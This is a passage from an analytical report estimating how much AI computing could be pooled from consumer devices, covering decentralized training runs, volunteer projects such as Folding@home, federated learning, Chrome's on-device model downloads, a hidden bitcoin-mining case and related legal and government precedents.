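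The model's prediction error stayed close to that of a reference run on dedicated hardware. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison measures only the effect of using unreliable, scattered machines, not how much the compression reduced quality.

Many of the contributors' computers were also unlike those in ordinary homes. Pluralis required 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 80 gigabytes of system memory, which ruled out phones and ordinary laptops. It also required a download speed of 200 megabits per second, because slower connections had failed more often in tests. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of system memory, which suggests that many were servers or rented machines with consumer graphics cards.

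Pluralis also provided much of the computing. It ran the first and last groups of layers entirely on its own machines, which supplied 30 percent of the network's rated speed. It placed 20 more machines among the middle layers. If these were as fast as its others, Pluralis supplied about 56 percent of the total and outside contributors supplied the rest. The whole network was rated at 39,749 trillion FLOP/s, about the same as 40 H100s.

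The Pluralis run stayed small because it admitted only about 60 contributors at a time. People tried to join from 612 internet addresses, but 404 of these never got in, mostly because of that cap. Pluralis had to limit the number of machines sharing each group of layers because, with too many, their parameters would drift apart. Doubling the number of willing participants therefore doesn't necessarily double the useful computing for training.

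### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after ordinary training, suits scattered devices better. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as a mathematical proof or a piece of code, and a program scores them. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so each device can work independently and send back only text, while a separate cluster does the training.

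The devices need new versions of the model as it improves. If they had to wait for the latest version before every attempt, slow connections would leave them idle. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they can use a version that is typically two to five steps old while downloading the next one in the background.

Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, which improved QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 nodes produced attempts, but does not say how many had consumer cards and how many had server chips. The system discarded any group of attempts with equal scores, which provided nothing to learn from. It therefore needed more attempts for each training step, and the scattered nodes used about four times as much computing as the training cluster, or about 80 percent of the total.

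The nodes avoided the 16-byte requirement, but they still had to run the model. At 4 bits per parameter, QwQ-32B takes up at least 16 gigabytes, too much for most phones. At full 16-bit precision, each new version of the model is 64 gigabytes and takes 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits per second. Slow devices would also return attempts made with outdated versions.

Prime Intellect used a datacenter for its next, larger run, INTELLECT-3. Scattered devices can do most of the computing in reinforcement learning, but a company with enough chips in one place has little reason to distribute the work.

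### Epoch AI's forecast and the record since

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that training a leading model over the internet was technically feasible, partly because INTELLECT-1 had used only some of the available methods. Stronger compression could allow a model eight times as large, trained with 64 times as much computation, and sending updates in the background could allow another fourfold increase in computation. Together, these methods would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the estimate for GPT-4, if somebody could assemble enough chips.

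Epoch AI thought it unlikely that training over the internet would reach the frontier this decade. The largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models, but were still about a thousand times smaller. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI expected growth to slow before then, judging by the size of past volunteer and cryptocurrency networks.

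Training runs in 2026 support that conclusion but not the 20-fold growth rate. Epoch AI put the largest runs at the end of 2025 at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Another 20-fold increase would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026. Covenant-72B, still the largest known run, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is within the 2025 range and about one fortieth of the estimate for GPT-4. If the training compute of leading models kept growing fivefold a year, the gap widened from about 1,000-fold to about 5,000-fold.

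Plans for larger runs have made little progress. BlockEden's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network behind Covenant-72B would attempt a model more than ten times as large. That summer, the network instead produced a model with 8.6 billion parameters. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, participants competed by training separate versions, and the best version became the starting point for the next round. The model scored 75.3 percent on MMLU, better than Covenant-72B. However, the contest did not pool computing, since losing versions added nothing to the final model. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a planned successor with 110 billion parameters, which had not yet begun training.

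Datacenter training grew faster even among open projects. Marin, a project that began at Stanford, started training a 535-billion-parameter model in August 2026. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the run at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over about three months. That is more than five times the computation of Covenant-72B, and more than any internet network had supplied to an open project. The run used 792 Nvidia chips in 11 racks. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, donated the computing.

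Progress on consumer hardware was real but started from a low level. Pluralis-8B showed that a changing group of gaming and workstation cards could train a model with billions of parameters, but at the same rate the network would need about 70 years to match the computation used for GPT-4. Luo and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that mixed hardware, unreliable connections and restrictive networks were still unsolved at the scale they hoped for. The largest model in their own tests, which ran across several universities, had about one billion parameters.

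A fleet operator would avoid some of these problems, because its devices are alike and it would have less need to check for dishonest participants. It would still be limited by memory and upload speed, and training would still become less efficient as the number of devices grows. For a manufacturer with millions of phones or cars, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning small models are therefore much more realistic than training a large model from scratch.

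## What volunteers and paid contributors have pooled so far

The estimate of usable capacity in American computers assumed that 10 percent of them would join a pool. Volunteer computing projects have asked owners to join since the 1990s, and far fewer than 10 percent joined even at the field's peak popularity.

### How volunteer computing works

A volunteer installs a small program and chooses a project. The program requests a job from the project's server, downloads the input, runs the job when the computer has time to spare, and uploads the result. Most projects use software called BOINC, which David Anderson's team at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing in 2002. It runs jobs at the lowest priority so that the owner's programs come first (Anderson, 2019, *BOINC*). On phones, it runs jobs only when the phone is plugged in and fully charged, and it communicates only over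 Wi-Fi.

Volunteers' computers sometimes return wrong answers, and some volunteers cheat to earn credit. The server therefore usually sends each job to two unrelated computers. It accepts the answers if they agree and sends the job to a third computer if they don't. Different processors can round numbers differently, so some projects accept small differences, while others send all copies of a job to computers of the same type. Doing everything twice would halve the pool's capacity. BOINC avoids most of this loss by keeping a record for each computer. Once a computer has returned enough correct answers in a row, the server checks it only occasionally.

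The arrangement is cheap for scientists because volunteers pay for the hardware, electricity and internet connection. Anderson estimates that a typical project spends about $100,000 a year on servers and staff, and that the larger ones get about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in return. At the long-outdated prices Anderson used, renting that much computing from Amazon would have cost $42 million a year. BOINC suits large numbers of separate jobs where the total finished matters more than how soon any one of them finishes. It is less suited to jobs that need a lot of memory or send a lot of data for each calculation, such as training a large AI model.

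### SETI@home and BOINC

SETI@home, which made volunteer computing famous, searched radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. It launched in 1999 and stopped sending out work in March 2020. According to *HEP@Home*, in its early years it ran on about a million computers and reached 60 trillion FLOP/s, five times the speed of a large conventional supercomputer of the time. *Astrophysics in 2006* (2007) reports just under 600,000 participants and more than 1.3 million computers in February 2007, though some participants may have stopped after signing up.

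Anderson counted about 700,000 active devices in some 30 volunteer projects at the end of 2018. They had 560,000 GPUs and delivered 9.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. *Personal Volunteer Computing* (2018) gives a similar number of computers for BOINC, 858,000, but only a quarter of the speed, which shows how rough such totals are. The 858,000 computers belonged to 175,000 people, an average of nearly five each, so the pool relied on a small group of enthusiasts.

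Anderson thought volunteer computing could become thousands of times larger. More than 2 billion personal computers were in use, and a new one had a peak speed of about 3 trillion FLOP/s. Studies suggested that 5 to 10 percent of people who learn about volunteer computing take part, and that their computers are available about 60 percent of the time:

2 billion × 3 trillion FLOP/s × 0.05 to 0.10 × 0.60 ≈ 1.8 to 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

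The actual pool had about 1/2,000 to 1/4,000 of that. Most of the shortfall came from low enrolment, since only 700,000 of the 2 billion devices, or 0.035 percent, were enrolled. Enrolled devices also delivered much less than their peak, averaging 133 billion FLOP/s each, or 4.4 percent of a new computer's speed. The earlier example for American computers assumed 15 percent after accounting for idle time and heat, which may be too high, although some volunteers' machines were older than the ones Anderson used for the peak.

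Individual projects are now small. The *View breakdown by BOINC version* pages list 11,618 active Windows computers for MilkyWay@home and, in 2026, 1,754 Windows and Linux computers for GPUGRID. Rosetta@home, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has registered about 4.5 million computers, but about 23,000, or 0.5 percent, count as active. Some machines may have registered more than once, but most of the gap must come from people who left.

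### How Folding@home divided its problem

Folding@home, which uses its own software instead of BOINC, simulates how proteins move and fold. Vijay Pande's research group at Stanford launched it in October 2000. Simulating the folding of even a small protein could take one computer thousands of years, and the work is hard to divide among computers because each moment of a simulation depends on the one before.

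Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023), in *Folding@home*, explain how the group got around this. A simple protein stays unfolded for a long time, then folds suddenly. If it has a constant chance *k* of folding in each unit of time, a single simulation has to run for an average of 1/*k* before the protein folds. With *M* separate simulations, the average wait for the first one to fold is:

1 ÷ (*M* × *k*)

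With a thousand computers, a simulated protein therefore folds a thousand times sooner, even though the computers exchange no data. The speedup is exactly a thousandfold only when the protein has a single large barrier to cross. Extra computers help less when there are several barriers. The researchers later developed statistical maps that combine many short simulations into a picture of a longer process.

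Each computer contacts the server only at the beginning and end of a job, which takes between tens of minutes and a few days. When the researchers studied the coronavirus's spike protein, they ran the part that needed more coordination in a datacenter. Using Microsoft's cloud service, they ran 22 simulations at a time, used the results to choose the next starting points, and repeated this 22 times. Volunteers' computers then ran far more simulations, each independent of the others, starting from the shapes the researchers had found.

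### The surge of 2020

Folding@home had about 30,000 active users in February 2020, when it began simulating proteins from the new coronavirus. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) report in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* that it grew from about 30,000 devices to more than a million in less than three months. Voelz and colleagues say the same growth took only a month. IPS News reports 400,000 volunteers in March and another 300,000 afterwards. Wondwossen gives the highest figure, 4.5 million volunteers, in *Leading an army of citizen scientists in the fight against COVID-19*. That figure may be a count of processor cores rather than volunteers, since the network had close to that many cores.

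The figure of a million seems to include everyone who had joined by then, since Zimmerman and colleagues' growth chart shows cumulative users. Fewer were computing at any one time. At the peak, about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores took part within a three-day period. Folding@home's processors had about eight cores each, so the cores came from roughly 600,000 computers.

The project was not ready for so many volunteers. It ran out of simulations to give them, and the data they sent back overloaded its servers until technology companies donated cloud computing. A large pool therefore needs a central system that can prepare work and collect results as fast as the devices compute.

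Graphics cards provided about 94 percent of Folding@home's speed under Zimmerman and colleagues' assumptions. Macs made up 7 percent of the computers in the project's statistics for March 25 but only 0.2 percent of the speed, because the software could not use their graphics chips. Users in the forum thread *F@H OS Stats* blamed problems with Apple's support for OpenCL, the programming system the project used on graphics chips. A pool's capacity therefore depends on both the hardware people own and whether the pool's software can use it.

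### Three figures for the peak

Zimmerman and colleagues put Folding@home's peak at 1.01 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Shilov's *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (2020) reproduced the project's own statistics, which gave 1.55 × 10¹⁸ on March 25. By mid-April the figure had reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸, which Epoch AI uses. Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020) quotes the project's April 13 announcement of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

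These are estimates, calculated by multiplying the number of devices by an assumed speed. Zimmerman and colleagues assumed 3.53 trillion FLOP/s for each GPU and 0.0127 trillion for each processor core:

280,000 × 3.53 trillion + 4.8 million × 0.0127 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

Applying the same speeds to the project's device counts for March 25 gives 1.6 × 10¹⁸, almost exactly the figure the project published. The difference must therefore come mainly from how long a device counts as active. Zimmerman and colleagues counted devices over three days, while the project counted every device that had returned a result in the previous 50 days. In mid-April, that 50-day window began in late February, before most volunteers had joined. The figure of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ would then include nearly everyone who joined during the surge and finished at least one job, even if they had already quit. If so, less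 than half of that capacity was active in any three-day period.

Both methods also overstate the number of operations performed, because their totals are in "x86" FLOP, an estimate of how many operations an ordinary processor would need for the same calculation. According to Folding@home's *FLOPS*, a GPU calculates an exponential in one operation, but the x86 count treats it as 20. In operations the hardware actually performs, the March total falls from 1.55 to 0.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The April peak, if the project counted it the same way, falls to about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, and the three-day figure to 0.53 × 10¹⁸.

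Mixing the hardware and x86 counts can make growth look faster than it was. Folding@home's *Project Timeline* describes the project passing 470 petaFLOPS (0.47 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) and then reaching 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which looks like a threefold increase. But a user's copy of the statistics from the earlier date shows 0.47 × 10¹⁸ by the hardware count and 0.96 × 10¹⁸ by the x86 count. Using the x86 count for both dates, the increase was about 1.6-fold.

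2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s equals about 2,500 H100s at the chip's peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and the hardware count of 1.2 × 10¹⁸ equals about 1,200. But protein simulations mostly use 32-bit numbers, and an H100 performs about 67 trillion FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At that rate, the hardware count for the volunteers' computers equals about 18,000 H100s, which is less than 2 percent of the number of chips in Colossus 2.

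### How the surge faded

There is little evidence of what happened next, because the project seems to have kept no public history of its speed. In *Historical TFLOPS stats*, a forum thread from 2025, one long-standing member recalled that people were enthusiastic for the first month and left when their power bills arrived. Running a 250-watt graphics card day and night costs about $31 a month at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Another user, citing an independent statistics site, wrote that the number of active users had mostly stayed between 8,000 and 12,000 since the pandemic. The site counts anyone who finishes one job a week as active. Its count may not be comparable with the project's own, but it suggests that Folding@home lost about 99 percent of the people who had joined and ended up smaller than it was before the surge.

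### What 100 days at the peak would have trained

Epoch AI used Folding@home to estimate how large a volunteer training run could be. At 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, 100 days of computing would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the estimate for training GPT-4. This assumes that every device in the 50-day count runs at its full assumed speed for all 100 days, and that training can be split up as easily as protein simulations. The table removes these assumptions one at a time.

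| Assumption | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's calculation | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Count only operations the hardware performs | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Also count only devices active within three days | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Also assume that half the volunteers leave every month | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Also allow for the inefficiency of training 280,000 copies | 1.6 to 4.7 × 10²³ |

The monthly loss of half the volunteers is a guess based on the forum's account. The last row applies the earlier estimates, very rough at this scale, of 25 to 50 percent more computation for every eightfold increase in copies. The result is between 1/130 and 1/45 of Epoch AI's figure, and at most about equal to the computation used for Covenant-72B.

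The result is too low because Zimmerman and colleagues deliberately assumed a slow speed for each GPU, about a third of what a good gaming card from 2014 could do. The true total may have been a few times higher. But the table ignores memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, a card with 8 gigabytes could train a model of at most 500 million parameters, unless the volunteers split a larger one between them. Epoch AI's figure is a reasonable measure of how much hardware a popular cause can attract for a short time, but it greatly overstates what that hardware could have trained.

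### Payment as a motive

Bitcoin shows how much computing people will provide for money. Its "miners" run machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the winner of each round receives new coins. Each guess is independent, so miners need almost no communication. Epoch AI estimates the value of the network by multiplying its speed, 943 exahashes (943 × 10¹⁸ guesses) per second, by one mining company's cost of $30 million for each exahash per second:

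943 × $30 million ≈ $28 billion

Epoch AI estimates that the same money would pay for an AI datacenter of about one gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin together that today's training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

The comparison concerns money, since the mining machines can't run AI models. It also has little bearing on people's existing devices. Only $18.9 million of each $30 million pays for mining machines, and the rest goes to buildings and power equipment. At the efficiency the company assumed, the whole network would draw about 14 gigawatts, nearly three quarters as much as all the datacenters in Epoch AI's database. People once mined Bitcoin on home computers, but competition favoured whoever had the most efficient machines and cheapest electricity, and mining moved to industrial sites. A network that pays for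 AI work could develop similarly, and its largest contributors would then be about as visible as other datacenters.

Some companies pay people to run AI jobs on devices they already own. Salad does this with gaming computers and Acurast with phones, and other schemes recruit Macs. Most public figures on the size of these networks come from the companies themselves. Counts of registered devices would be a poor guide to how many are in use, given how few of Rosetta@home's registered computers are still active.

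Datacenter prices limit how much such networks can pay. At the $50 an hour that eight B200 chips cost to rent, one H100-equivalent costs about $2.50 an hour. If a datacenter chip achieves 30 percent of its peak and a gaming card rated at 400 TOPS achieves 10 percent, the card's work is worth:

(400 ÷ 1,979) × $2.50 × (10 ÷ 30) ≈ 17 cents an hour

A card drawing 400 watts would use about 7 cents of electricity in that time. That leaves 10 cents for the owner and the company to share, before any discount to customers for using less reliable machines and sending their data to strangers' homes. Some owners of gaming computers might accept this.

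Phones earn far less. A 30-TOPS phone that achieves 1 percent of its peak would do about 1.5 cents' worth of work in a 12-hour night, and at 5 watts it would use a cent of electricity. The Hailo chip that Tummalapalli and colleagues tested achieved only 0.05 percent of its peak when generating text, which means many phones would lose money. A network can temporarily pay owners more than the work is worth by issuing its own cryptocurrency, but customers' fees alone could not fund those payments.

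### How many owners join

| Pool | Active devices or people | Share of 2 billion personal computers |
|---|---|---|
| BOINC, end of 2018 | 700,000 devices | 0.035% |
| Folding@home, three days at the 2020 peak | about 600,000 computers | 0.03% |
| Folding@home, everyone who had joined by then | more than 1 million devices | 0.05% |
| Folding@home, 2025 | 8,000 to 12,000 users | about 0.0005% |

These shares are about a hundredth of the 5 to 10 percent participation that Anderson reports among people who know about volunteer computing. Lack of awareness may not fully explain the gap, since Folding@home enrolled only about one computer in two thousand in 2020, despite worldwide publicity and many people being at home and eager to help. The studies Anderson cites may also count people who try the software once, while the table mostly counts those still using it.

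If 0.05 percent of the AI-capable computers in American homes and offices joined a pool, and the other assumptions stayed the same, their usable capacity would be:

5.25 million × 0.0005 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 390 H100-equivalents

That is about the capacity of the 160 server chips that trained Covenant-72B. Gaming computers could raise the total, because their owners have joined more readily and newer cards are much faster. Suppose 280,000 GPUs took part again, as at Folding@home's peak, and each provided 100 to 400 TOPS. Before deductions for heat and idle time, they would provide 14,000 to 57,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 to 5 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

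An AI project would probably find volunteers harder to recruit than Folding@home did. Voelz and colleagues write that people joined Folding@home out of scientific curiosity, because of a personal connection to a disease, or because they enjoyed competing for points. A company training a commercial model could award points, but it couldn't offer a scientific or medical cause. Open AI projects have more appeal, but people tried to join the Pluralis-8B training run from only 612 internet addresses.

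Folding@home also had help from companies that could reach owners directly. Google added a button to its browser toolbar that let people volunteer their computers. Sony worked with the project on a PlayStation 3 version, which ran until November 2012 and helped make Folding@home the first distributed system to sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The low enrolment rates for personal computers come from projects that mostly had to persuade each owner to find and install a program, so they are a poor guide to how many devices a manufacturer could enrol through a software update.

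## What manufacturers can already run on devices they have sold

Low enrolment kept volunteer projects small, but a manufacturer can use its next software update to add a program to every device it has sold. In the earlier example for American computers, enrolling every device instead of 10 percent of them multiplied usable capacity by ten.

### Control after the sale

Most phones, cars and consoles run only operating software that the manufacturer has approved. The manufacturer signs each update with a secret number, called a private key. Every device carries a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, and rejects any update that fails the check. This protects owners, since a criminal who tampers with an update can't produce a valid signature for it. It also lets whoever holds the private key decide what runs on the whole fleet. Owners of personal computers can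 usually install a different operating system, but most keep the one that came with the machine and accept its updates.

An operator can also measure devices before giving them work. Google says Chrome runs a short graphics test on each computer and uses the result to choose between the 4-billion-parameter and 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemini Nano. Chrome installs neither if the hardware is too weak. Volunteer projects have to guard against participants who cheat, but a phone maker can use attestation, a cryptographic check that a phone is genuine and runs unmodified software.

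Customers also accept terms of use that typically let the company update software and collect diagnostic data, so the company can argue that it already has their consent. Courts don't always accept this argument. It failed for Google in a 2025 case about idle phones.

### One round of keyboard training

Federated learning is the strongest evidence that operators already run computations across their customers' devices. Google introduced it around 2016 to train models on what people type on their phones without collecting the text. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system, which trained models for Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, among other uses.

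A round of training begins when phones check in with Google's server. A phone does this only while it is idle, charging and on a connection without data charges, such as Wi-Fi. Tens of thousands may check in during the same period. The server picks a few hundred and tells the rest when to try again. It sends each chosen phone the current model and a plan, which is a file of instructions for the training. The phone trains the model on its own stored examples and sends back only the resulting change. If the owner picks up the phone halfway through, the training stops. The server then averages the changes, giving more weight to phones with more examples:

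new model = old model + sum of (examples on each phone × change from that phone) ÷ total examples

DiLoCo, the low-communication method for training over the internet, uses the same basic procedure with far more powerful machines.

Between 6 and 10 percent of phones drop out of a typical round because of errors, lost connections or owners who start using them. The server therefore invites 30 percent more phones than it needs and stops waiting once enough have replied, so that slow phones do not delay the rest. In one log of about 1.5 million training sessions, 75 percent delivered a usable result, 22 percent finished too late, and 2 percent stopped partway. This design therefore wasted about a quarter of the phones' work.

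By 2019 the system covered about 10 million phones a day, with up to 10,000 taking part at once. In one mostly American group, participation peaked at night, when four times as many phones took part as at the quietest hour.

Engineers could start several experiments a day without updating the software on the phones, because each plan was a file that the phones downloaded. Bonawitz and colleagues also noted that little in the design was specific to machine learning, and they hoped to extend it to other kinds of computation. So seven years ago Google had most of a general system for sending jobs to customers' phones. Under its internal controls, the server accepted a plan only if engineers had built it from code their colleagues had reviewed and it passed tests of its memory use and other demands on the phone.

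### Small models and a return to the server

Gboard's model for predicting the next word had 1.4 million parameters. Training it took five days and 3,000 rounds, and used 600 million sentences from 1.5 million people. If a sentence averages ten words and each word counts as one token, the total computation was:

6 × 1.4 million parameters × 6 billion words ≈ 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

An H100 running at 30 percent of its peak would need less than three minutes for this. Such a tiny model would run less efficiently than that, but the job would still be trivial for a datacenter. Google wanted the text on the phones, which it had chosen not to collect, and did not need their computing power. Adding phones beyond a few hundred per round also brought diminishing returns. Federated learning is therefore good evidence of how many devices an operator can reach, but it provides little evidence of how much useful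 computing they could supply.

*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google had launched more than thirty Gboard language models with formal privacy guarantees by 2024. But the systems then in use could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than the 8.6 billion in Pluralis-8B. The main bottleneck had become the phones' memory and computing speed. Google's engineers called training across phones "often possible but seldom easy", because the phones differed in speed, connection, data and software version.

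Apple and Meta have built similar systems. Apple used its system to train models for personalised speech recognition in Siri and for the iPhone keyboard. Meta's system, Papaya, lets each phone train at its own pace and adds late results to the model with an adjusted weight, so less of the phones' work is wasted.

Google, which has perhaps the most experience of training models on customers' phones, has since moved most of that computation to datacenters, after finding another way to protect the data. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, in which phones encrypt their training examples and upload them. Servers then train the model inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that even the server's operator is not supposed to be able to see into. Only programs that Google has listed in a public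 log can decrypt the data. Google made the change partly because training on phones limited the size of the models and depended on when phones were available. Gboard models now train faster and are more accurate, with stronger privacy guarantees.

### Models that arrived without a clear request

Operators run finished models on customers' devices, sometimes without asking first. Alexander Hanff based his complaint about Chrome on a test he described in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*. On April 23, 2026, he created a new Chrome profile used only by a program that opened websites automatically. The next day, Chrome installed the model in 14 minutes and 28 seconds, according to a log of file changes that macOS keeps and Chrome can't edit.

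Google's documentation offers a possible explanation. If Chrome's AI scam detection is active in a new profile, the download can start when a website merely checks whether the browser's AI functions are available, without any request from the user.

Chrome's unsolicited downloads of Gemini Nano were probably not new, as 9to5Google (2026) pointed out, because Google had announced the model for Chrome in 2024. A Google spokesperson, quoted in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*, defended the model as a way to detect scams without sending users' data to the cloud. If users deleted the file, Chrome downloaded it again unless they also turned off the feature. Google said it had been adding a switch for this since February 2026, but heise online's *Commotion about unsolicited AI file downloads in Chrome* reported that the switch had not yet appeared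 when heise checked.

Google did not withdraw the model after the complaints. In August, Kerns (2026) recalled in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI models* that users had been "confused and annoyed", and reported that Chrome now needed about 20 gigabytes of free space before downloading the 4-gigabyte model. Microsoft also raised the storage requirement for AI in its own browser, according to Brinkmann (2026) in *Chrome may use an extra 20 gigabytes of storage on your devices*.

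Google has not published how many computers have the model. Hanff's range of 100 million to 1 billion is an illustration based on Chrome's total number of users. There is a firmer figure for phones: Android Developers Blog (2026) puts Gemini Nano on more than 140 million Android devices. On these, a system service called AICore manages the models and updates them in the background. At 30 TOPS each, the phones' nominal capacity is:

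140 million × 30 TOPS ÷ 1,979 ≈ 2.1 million H100-equivalents

This is nearly twice the capacity of Colossus 2, and the phones already have a language model and a service to update it. None of the sources describes Google using the phones for anyone but their owners.

Besides Google, any website with an ordinary encrypted connection can run Chrome's model on a visitor's computer without asking permission, showing an indicator or facing a limit on use, according to *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* by the security company TrendAI.

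### What the work would cost

If an operator ran its own jobs on these devices, the devices' owners would pay for the electricity. The table assumes that the devices work 12 hours a night and that electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Device | Power | Electricity per night | Cost to the owner per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 5 W | 0.06 kWh | $0.31 |
| Tesla with AI4 | 100 W | 1.2 kWh | $6.12 |
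| Computer with a fast gaming card | 400 W | 4.8 kWh | $24.48 |

Few people would notice 31 cents on a bill, but they might notice a warm phone. The power figure for phones is also plausible for training. *EFFEKT* (2026) reports that power use never exceeded 7 watts in a small federated learning test with up to four devices active at a time.

Phones would have to do this computing while plugged in. Running at 5 watts for twelve hours a night would use about four full charges of a typical 15-watt-hour battery. Apple designs its recent iPhones to keep 80 percent of their battery capacity after 1,000 full charges, which a phone running on battery power would reach in about 250 nights. Plugging the phone in avoids most of this wear, although heat still ages the battery.

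Sending new models to phones uses far more data than sending documents. Chrome downloads the whole model again for every update. Sending a 4-gigabyte model to 300 million phones would take 1.2 exabytes, or 1.2 billion gigabytes. Over a mobile network, one download could use up a customer's monthly allowance.

What would the operator gain? At 1 percent of their peak, 300 million phones rated at 30 TOPS would do the work of about 150,000 H100s running at 30 percent. At $2.50 an hour for each H100, that is worth:

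150,000 × $2.50 × 12 hours ≈ $4.5 million a night, or $1.6 billion a year

This is a small reward for a company of Apple's size. Its revenue in fiscal 2025 was about $416 billion, and it kept a little under half of that after the direct cost of its products. Losing 1 percent of its sales would therefore cost it about $2 billion a year, more than the phones' work would be worth. The estimate is also high for text generation. If phones reached only 0.05 percent of their peak performance, as the Hailo chip did in Tummalapalli and colleagues' test, their work would be worth about $80 million a year, while their owners would pay $1.1 billion for the electricity.

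Owners can also measure what a device does, although they may not do so for some time. In January 2017 Apple released an update that slowed down iPhones with worn batteries, without clearly telling their owners. That December, John Poole, whose company makes a popular speed test, published results from many phones that revealed the pattern. Apple admitted the practice within days and later agreed to pay up to $500 million to settle lawsuits. Owners could feel the slowdown, but it had gone unexplained for 11 months.

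### A hidden Bitcoin miner

The video game company ESEA provides a closer precedent, because its software secretly used customers' computers to make money. Players paid $6.95 a month and installed an anti-cheating program that gave ESEA full access to their computers. According to the New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint*, the company's developer, Sean Hunczak, used this program in April 2013 to mine bitcoins on customers' graphics cards. The code ran only when customers were away, which it detected partly by checking for mouse movement.

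The mining lasted less than three weeks. Customers complained that the program was using too much of their computers' capacity, according to Softpedia's *The firm says it has settled the charges*. GameSpot's *E-Sports Entertainment agrees on settlement with the state of New Jersey* reports that ESEA's co-founder, Eric Thunberg, first said the mining had earned $280, then corrected this to $3,602.21. The program had taken over more than 14,000 computers, so it earned about 26 cents from each.

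ESEA agreed to a $1 million settlement without admitting the allegations. It had to pay $325,000, about 90 times what the mining had earned, and the state would drop the rest if the company kept a clean record for ten years, according to PCR's *Rogue employee used hidden software on 14,000 PCs to make $3,700* (2013).

ESEA and New Jersey gave different accounts of how many staff knew. ESEA said that it had tested the idea and dropped it, and that one employee then carried on alone. New Jersey alleged that Thunberg had supervised the work and let Hunczak develop the code on company time. It also alleged that ESEA kept no proper records of the updates its employees sent out. A large manufacturer would need many more people to prepare the jobs, approve the update and collect the results, and any of them could reveal the scheme. But where controls are as weak as New Jersey alleged, one or two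 people can misuse a whole fleet.

### Legal exposure

Even a small use of customers' resources can become expensive, as Google's dispute over idle phones shows. Android phones sent data to Google over mobile networks while idle. In July 2025 a jury in San Jose ordered Google to pay $314.6 million to Android users in California, according to BusinessWorld's *Google hit with $314 million US verdict in cellular data class action*. Google said the transfers kept phones secure and reliable, and that it would appeal. The jury rejected its argument that users had agreed to its terms of service, GuruFocus' *Google Slammed With Massive Android Verdict* reports.

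The case covered about 14 million people, so the award comes to about $22 per person. If a phone's work is worth 1.5 cents a night, the operator would have to use it every night for about four years to earn that much.

Users in other states got far less. Google agreed to pay them $135 million while denying wrongdoing, and a federal judge gave final approval in August 2026, according to MLex's *Google wins final approval of $135m settlement of Android data litigation* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Google’s $135 Million Deal to End Phone Data Suit Gets First Nod* (2026) reported that each user will probably receive no more than $2. An operator could earn that back in under five months, so damages on this scale would be a weak deterrent.

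The plaintiffs in California argued that Google could have waited for Wi-Fi instead of using data they had paid for, according to The Record's *California jury orders Google to pay $314 million over data transfers*. Phones in Google's own federated learning system train only on connections without data charges, so an operator that followed that system's rules would avoid this complaint, though it would still use its customers' electricity.

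### Orders from governments

A government could try to force an operator to use its fleet. In February 2016 an American judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789. The FBI needed Apple because the phone would accept only software with Apple's signature. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. Also in February 2016, a judge in New York turned down a similar request. Each case concerned a single phone in a criminal investigation, so they offer little support for an order to run jobs on millions of phones whose owners are not suspected of any crime.

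Other countries' powers are broader or more secret. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets the government order companies to maintain technical means of surveillance and forbids them to reveal such orders. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had given Apple one the month before, demanding access to encrypted backups. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and a Chinese manufacturer would find it much harder than Apple to refuse in public.

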